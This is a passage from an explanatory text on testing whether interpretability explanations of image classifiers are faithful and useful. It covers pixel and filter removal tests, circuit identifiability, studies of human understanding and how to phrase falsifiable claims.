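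The effect of masking depends on which filters are masked and what values replace them. Masking $x$ and $y$ together would leave the neuron at zero. Setting only $y$ to its mean of 1 would make the neuron add 4 to the cowbird logit, instead of the 6 it adds when $y$ is set to zero. On a fainter wing, where both filters are at 0.5, zeroing $y$ adds 1 to the logit, but setting it to the mean adds nothing.

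The practical response is to repeat each removal, replacing the removed values with zeros, means and values from other images in turn. A result that holds for all three replacements is less likely to be an artefact of one, though all three could still produce unfamiliar combinations of values. The certified tests by Hadad and colleagues, described in the first section, show that this is a real concern for convolutional networks.

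### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

Removing pixels causes the same problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information about the object, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

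Remove and retrain, or ROAR, is a test for comparing heat-map methods. For each method, researchers replace the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that it ranks highest, in both the training and the test images. They then train five new networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. A bigger drop in accuracy counts in the method's favour.

Hooker and colleagues tested what retraining adds by using artificial data in which they knew which inputs mattered. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which were related to the label, and they removed the numbers in the worst order, leaving those four until last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model it held steady until 75% of the numbers were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

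Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of heat-map methods on three datasets of photographs. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

However, retraining produces a different network, which can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class is lost when the pixels are removed. If two parts of a bird are equally informative, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network used only one.

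*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also learn from the shape of what is missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues give a simple example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), where the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, but removing the marked pixels leaves a hole in the same place, and a retrained network can classify the image from the position of the hole. Its accuracy never falls, so the heat map scores badly even though it marks the right pixels.

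Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

ROAR depends on the left-hand side, but the quantity of interest is the first term on the right, the class information in the pixels that remain. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, as when all the removed pixels have one special colour.

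Their replacement, remove and debias (ROAD), fills the holes with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to see. It needs no retraining and saves up to 99% of the computation. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the alternative of measuring accuracy with a substitute model trained on images with about half their pixels masked at random. This model has been trained to handle missing pixels, but it is again not the network that the explanation describes.

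The smoothness of a map also affects its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10 in which smoothing one method's maps made it score as well as the best method, much as smoothing improved the pathway-gradient maps. This is probably because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a solid block. The number of training runs is a further limit. Khakzar and colleagues needed 105, so they left out ImageNet.

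One could adapt ROAR to filters by masking the selected ones and retraining the later layers. If accuracy recovered, the remaining filters must contain enough information for the task, but the original network may not have used them.

### Why two tests can rank methods differently

Suppose the toy classifier has two identical red filters, an eye filter and a branch filter, and chooses blackbird as long as one red filter is on. Two methods rank the four filters by importance:

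| Ranking, most important first | Keep only the top filter | Remove the top three |
|---|---|---|
| red 1, eye, branch, red 2 | blackbird | blackbird |
| eye, red 1, red 2, branch | cowbird | cowbird |

The ranking that starts with a red filter does better when the test is to keep the label with as few filters as possible, while the ranking that starts with the eye filter does better when the test is to destroy the label by removing the top filters. Both tests are working correctly, but they favor different rankings because the first measures sufficiency, the second measures necessity, and the duplicate filters make the two differ.

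Pixel tests have the same two versions, removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. Tests based on different ideas can disagree even more. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test, but Binder and colleagues found that it clearly beat plain and integrated gradients when they blurred image regions in order of importance and tracked the model's output.

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how widespread such disagreement is. They ran eight heat-map methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets, removing pixels in both orders. The ranking of the methods often changed with the network, the dataset or the order, but it changed little between checkpoints of the same training run. ROAD, which was designed to make rankings consistent, did no better than simple baselines on this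 wider range of networks and images. Anyone who claims that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to name the network, the data and the test.

### Planted cues

All of these tests would be easier to judge if we knew the correct explanation. We can sometimes know it by making images in which one cue determines the label, as Kroeger and Bindschaedler did with coloured patches on images of cats and dogs.

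Yona and Greenfeld added a control that makes this kind of test much harder for an unfaithful method to pass. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. Because both networks use the same images, a method that only highlights whatever stands out should produce the same map for each. In the published examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation each highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

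They also made pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso's group of classes counted towards the label. The maps for the trained network highlighted the relevant half. This evidence is weaker because the network was only about 77% accurate and may sometimes have used the wrong half. In any planted-cue test, one should first scramble the cue and check that accuracy collapses.

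The equivalent test for a path is to train two networks on the same images with different labels, and check whether each network's path runs through filters that respond to the cue needed to predict its labels. Passing this test shows that the method can find a cue such as a red square. In real images, the evidence for a bird species may be spread over hundreds of faint patterns, which the method could still miss.

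### New seeds and new images

A search that starts from random values or processes images in random order should be run several times. The path should be tested on images that were not used to choose it, including different kinds of image from the same class.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of the same language task, for example with two people in a sentence instead of three. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. Image classes also contain variants, so a path found on male red-winged blackbirds may fail on the streaky brown females.

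A biased method can make the same mistake every time, so a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. GEN-CNP's paths were very consistent within a class, but possibly because of its generator. Unstable explanations aren't necessarily wrong, since several different paths may all be right.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one consistent with the evidence. Evidence about a classifier's behaviour is often consistent with many explanations. Suppose 20 filters each add 1 to blackbird's lead and a constant subtracts 9.5. At least ten filters are needed to produce the label, and any ten are enough. There are therefore 184,756 sufficient sets of this minimum size, all with the same output. They are equally good explanations, so no test of size or faithfulness can distinguish them. If two searches each returned one of these sets at random, the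 sets would share five filters on average.

Any ten of the 20 filters are enough, but a picture of one path with ten filters can't show this. Reporting what the sets of ten have in common wouldn't help either, because no filter belongs to all of them.

The thousands of minimal concept sets per image in the previous section suggest that real classifiers behave somewhat like this. Stricter requirements, such as matching the hidden activations or excluding neurons that were dead in the original run, rule out many candidates but may still leave more than one.

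The meaning of a filter can be ambiguous in the same way. If all the wings in a set of photographs are red and nothing else is, "red" and "wing" predict the filter's activations equally well. A photograph of a red flower or a black wing would distinguish between them, but more photographs of the same kind would not.

A single faithful circuit can also hide several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, for two unrelated tasks: addition, and remembering which object is in which box. They then ran the same search on an equal mixture of the two. On the scale used for $f(C)$, where 1 means full recovery, the results were:

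| Circuit found on | Recovery on addition | Recovery on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 98% came from at least one of the separate circuits, but only 28% came from both. Anyone who saw only the bottom row might miss this and conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. A path for a whole image class could similarly mix different sets of filters, such as those for male and for female blackbirds. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections contribute to each answer, then searching within each group. For an image classifier, the gate vectors that separated side views of a tench from photographs of anglers could be used to form the groups.

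### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that choosing between two circuits by their faithfulness scores can select the worse one. They compared circuits of equal size on language tasks. The faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. Separately, they counted how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on new prompts or, on one task, a valid answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit that does worse on this second measure has the higher faithfulness score.

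They first made the circuits by editing known ones, so no search method could be at fault, and misranking still occurred on all 14 tasks. They then compared circuits found by four common search methods. With removal values from other prompts, the share of misranked pairs in ordinary pretrained models ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the search method. Pooled over the methods, the shares were:

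| Removal value in the faithfulness score | Pretrained models | Small models with built-in mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Value from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Random guessing would misrank about half of the pairs, so a misranking rate of 41.2% is little better than chance. But the reference measure also involves removal, always with values from other prompts, so some of the increase down the table may reflect the mismatch between the two removal values. The errors in the top row also had little effect, since choosing the wrong circuit there lowered agreement by one or two percentage points on average.

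The models with built-in mechanisms provide stronger evidence because their true circuit is known. In one of them, scoring with zeros ranked an edited circuit above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, and these edited circuits did 61 points worse on the yardstick on average. Scoring with means never ranked an edited circuit above the true one in that model.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the unfamiliar states that removal creates. To test this, they restored some of the removed signals to their normal values in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and it still worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of removed connections was enough. But the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search can overturn correct rankings.

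These results concern transformer language models, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to image classifiers. Setting values to zero may be less harmful in a convolutional network, where ReLU makes zero common. But the same cause applies there, since a convolutional filter also computes something different when its inputs change. Evidence on image classifiers from Hadad and colleagues and from Duan and colleagues is consistent with this. A small difference in one faithfulness score is therefore a poor reason to prefer one path to another.

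### A verdict on one path

Suppose a VGG-16 classifies 200 species of birds. A gate search on 100 photographs of male red-winged blackbirds selects 40 of the 1,536 filters in the last three convolutional layers. The caption reads: "The network recognises red-winged blackbirds by these 40 filters, which detect the red shoulder." The results below are invented, and each row with photographs uses 50 that were not in the search.

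| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the layers above and search again | 2 of the 40 filters recur; chance would give 1 | pass |
| Zero the 40 filters, males | Label changes on 41; at most 6 for any of 99 matched random sets | pass |
| Set the 40 to their means, males | Label changes on 37; at most 5 for random sets | pass |
| Keep only the 40, zeros elsewhere, males | Label stays on 49 | pass |
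| The same mask on other species | "Red-winged blackbird" on 38 | fail |
| Keep only the 40, means elsewhere, males | Label stays on 17 | fail |
| Zero the 40 filters, females | Label changes on 7 | fail |
| Search five more times on new males | 26 of the 40 filters recur every time | mixed |
| Paint the shoulder black, males | Label changes on 44, and the 26 filters lose 70% of their activity; painting an equal area of belly changes 2 labels | pass |
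| Restore the 26 filters' old activations after painting | Original label returns on 33 of the 44 | pass |

The 40 filters are not sufficient in any useful sense. They kept the label on 49 males only because zeroing everything else removed the evidence for the other species, which is also why the same mask made the network classify most other birds as blackbirds. When average evidence was left in place, the 40 filters usually failed to preserve the label.

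The claim that the label *depends* on these filters is much better supported. It holds with two removal values, on new photographs and against matched controls. The painting experiments connect the filters to the red shoulder, and restoring 26 of them usually undid the paint's effect. The other 14 changed from search to search, so they may be interchangeable with filters outside the path.

The caption is also wrong about the class. The network gave most photographs of females the same label without these filters, so it must recognise them in some way that this path doesn't explain.

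## Testing whether people understand more, and wording the claim

The tests in the previous section check whether an explanation is faithful to the network, but a reader may learn nothing even from a faithful explanation. Researchers who study readers measure whether readers like the explanation, whether it helps them predict what the network will do, or whether it helps them find the network's faults. An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so researchers who claim that it improves understanding should state which measure they used.

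### Whether people like the explanation

Tariq and colleagues ran a satisfaction survey on their bird classifier. They recruited 30 people who knew little about computer vision and 10 who routinely train image classifiers. Each person saw the network's decisions on ten photographs, with explanations from three methods and a short guide to reading them. The methods were the researchers' own filter explanations, Grad-CAM, and SCOUT, a heat-map method that highlights what separates two classes. The mean ratings were:

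| Group and question | Filters | Grad-CAM | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts: understandability | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Non-experts: usefulness | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Non-experts: confidence | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Experts: understandability | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Experts: usefulness | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Experts: confidence | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The paper gives the scale as 0 to 4, but a mean of 4.5 is impossible on that scale. The non-experts' mean confidence rating of 4.0 doesn't fit either, because all 30 would have had to answer 4, and the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.9. The ratings probably ran from 1 to 5.

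The experts preferred the filters by a wide margin. Among non-experts, the filters led Grad-CAM by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and individual ratings varied by about a point, so that lead could be due to chance. Nobody in the survey had to predict a label or spot a mistake, so the ratings show only that people *felt* they understood the network. A good control would have been to show some participants filters chosen for a different photograph. If those filters had scored nearly as well, that would have meant people were rating the format of the explanation rather than its content.

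Trust can even fall as understanding rises. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied charts that explain classifiers of tabular data, such as loan applications. Charts that people understood better tended to make them see more bias in the model, and people who saw more bias trusted it less. Trust can also rise for bad reasons. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a discriminatory model. The explanations came with one of three levels of persuasive extras, which, according to the title, led to unjustified support for the model. Neither experiment used images, but the same effects could distort a satisfaction survey of an image classifier.

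The explanations people find natural may also differ from those that show how the network separates classes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a network's mistakes on handwritten digits and doodles by editing the image. Many algorithms look for the smallest edit that changes the label, but people made larger, meaningful edits that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. An algorithm that imitated these edits might please its users more, but it would reveal less about the network's boundary between the two classes. According to a survey that Delaney and colleagues cite, researchers had tested only about 7% of such methods specifically on users.

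### Predicting what a filter will do

If someone understands what a filter responds to, they should be able to predict how its activation changes when part of the image is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, turned this into an experiment on InceptionV1:

1. Take a photograph that strongly activates a filter.
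2. Make two copies and cover part of each with a plain square. In one copy the square goes where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it lowers it least.
3. Show a participant nine reference images for the filter, and ask which copy activates it more.

Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition. They chose correctly in 67% of trials with optimised images as references, in 66% to 67% with ordinary photographs or other kinds of reference, and in 60% with no references. Guessing would give 50%. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 34% of trials with optimised images and in 20% without references.

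The optimised images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, which requires no references, scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the workers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores. Results varied a lot between filters. One filter, whose references were plainly yellow and black, was easy, while another had no obvious common feature in either its references or its test images.

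Larger networks have not made this easier. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants saw example images that excite a unit most and least, then picked which of two new photographs excites it more. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no newer network scored higher than GoogLeNet.

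That 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most extreme in the collection. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activations. These still activate the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the references were optimised images. People had learned to recognise the unit's strongest responses but had learned little about the rest of its behaviour.

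Even the 80% includes some answers that people reached by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the most exciting reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been guessing, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could still work out what the unit did not respond to. The ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 study, at 83% to the transformer's 80%, but the transformer is ahead when each model's score is measured from these new baselines.

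Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that had no wrong option to eliminate. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs and their heat maps, all for one feature. Some then clicked where the feature would be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The features came from sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. In total, 377 people passed the quality checks.

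| Network | Pointing score (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least on what they were. The confidence ratings are close together, so DINOv2's first place may not mean much, but people evidently didn't notice that they understood its features less well. Features confined to a small part of the image tended to be easier, which can help in choosing filters to show. The pointing score has a weakness, because it compares each click with a heat map, which is itself an explanation. A second heat-map method gave broadly the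 same ranking of networks, though.

All these experiments concern the activation of one unit or feature. Predicting the network's label is a different task, since a person could know what one filter does without being able to predict any decision. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews two studies that tested whether heat maps help people predict a network's output. In one, the maps did not improve people's predictions of a network that answers questions about images. In the other, they helped only weakly with predicting a classifier's output on new images.

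### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

An engineer who inspects a classifier usually doesn't know what might be wrong with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation by adding a cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of training images. To test a network, they added the cue to images that it had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved into the class with the planted cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

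They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the network's predictions. The first kind, SmoothGrad, is a heat map averaged over noisy copies of the image. The second, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept defined in advance. The third lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

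| Explanation | Not warned: sound network | Not warned: faulty network | Warned: sound network | Warned: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV users rejected the faulty network, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user doesn't know what to look for.

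Even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV users gave the faulty network a median rating a point below the sound network's, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. The warning lowered TCAV users' median ratings of both networks by a point, leaving the gap unchanged. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer with mild doubts might well put the network into use.

A heat map can also wrongly suggest that a network relies on a feature. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network they had. They could have found out by removing the tag and checking whether the predicted label changed.

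*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing explanation methods and takes the opposite position, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The disagreement is partly about what "detecting" means, because an explanation can contain evidence of a fault that a person would miss.

### The case for partial explanations

Incomplete explanations can still be useful. To find a bug, you need only one real dependence that shouldn't be there, and you can ignore the rest of the computation. For example, the incomplete circuit for the bee classifier described earlier was enough to expose the classifier's reliance on petals.

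*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a similar case in which a network labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Other methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would fit almost any bird, while the paper's method produced "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of that heron do show wetlands. The phrase explains very little of the network and may be wrong, but one could test it in a single experiment by pasting the jay onto a dry background and seeing whether the label changes.

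Large research groups have moved in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to fully understand models' mechanisms towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

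The defence covers only the faults that an explanation reveals. Even if a path contains no filter for the background, the background may still affect the classification through filters outside the path. A clean-looking explanation is therefore a poor reason to declare a network safe. The people who gave a faulty dog classifier a 3 or 4 show how easily someone could make that mistake.

### How claims outgrow their evidence

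It is easy to claim too much from a single striking example. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and to show where an example lies in the whole distribution. For the pineapple that became a swing, for instance, a reader would want to know how many mistakes the researchers looked through before choosing it.

Searching through many filters has the same effect. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotional scenes, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for them. Similarly, if each irrelevant filter has a one in a hundred chance of looking convincing, about five will look convincing in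 a layer of 512 irrelevant filters.

Naming a neuron adds another layer of interpretation. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron that responds to images of random noise. Its optimised image may be a plain grey square, and a name based on that image would be wrong. Even a fitting name doesn't show that the model relies on the neuron for the task the name suggests. Researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, but removing it barely affected the model's ability to label sentiment.

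Readers can mistake a sufficient set for the cause of a decision, even when the set gives nearly every bird the same label, as the blackbird mask does. That mask came from the last convolutional layer, and results from that layer describe how the network combined its final features into a label. Calling this the network's reasoning leaves out the twelve earlier convolutional layers that turned pixels into those features.

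### Writing a claim that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos argue that the main remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They show how to do this by improving one claim in steps:

| Strength | Claim | What is wrong or better |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function. | No result could contradict "foundation". |
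| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons. | Some may exist by chance, or exist without mattering. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower it. | It names an experiment and an outcome that could fail to occur. |
| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on mixtures of neurons, removing a mixture that represents curves should do more damage. | It predicts where the damage falls and how large it is, and tests a rival explanation. |

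They add that the strong version separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems to overstate what it shows, since both of its experiments remove something. Showing sufficiency would require another experiment that keeps only the curve neurons.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists what a falsifiable claim about a bug requires: a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Tariq and colleagues, for example, blamed filter 504 and the orange wing spot when the bird classifier mistook a blackbird for a myrtle warbler. To make the claim about the filter testable, researchers would first check that it responds to branches in new photographs of many species. They would then predict that switching it off corrects more of these mistakes than switching off equally active filters does, and decide in advance how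 many corrections are required.

Until someone runs such tests, the wording has to stay close to what the researchers observed. The captions on the left below are invented but typical of how people summarise such results.

| Overstated caption | What the test showed |
|---|---|
| "The network recognised this blackbird by 13 filters." | With the other 499 filters in the last convolutional layer set to zero, the network still chose "red-winged blackbird". The mask layer that selected the 13 produced the same label on 99.1% of all test photographs. |
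| "The branch filter made the network see a warbler." | Filter 504 was the most active of the filters that the mask kept for this photograph. In the three warbler photographs that excite it most, it responds mainly to branches. |
| "The network identifies herons by their wetland background." | For one jay that the network labelled a little blue heron, the method returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of that heron show wetlands. |

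The corrected versions are longer, but they clearly show which experiments are missing, namely switching off filter 504 for the warbler and changing the background for the heron. For the blackbird, the earlier recall test already supports a better claim, that the network depended on the 31 masked filters for most of the blackbirds it had recognised.
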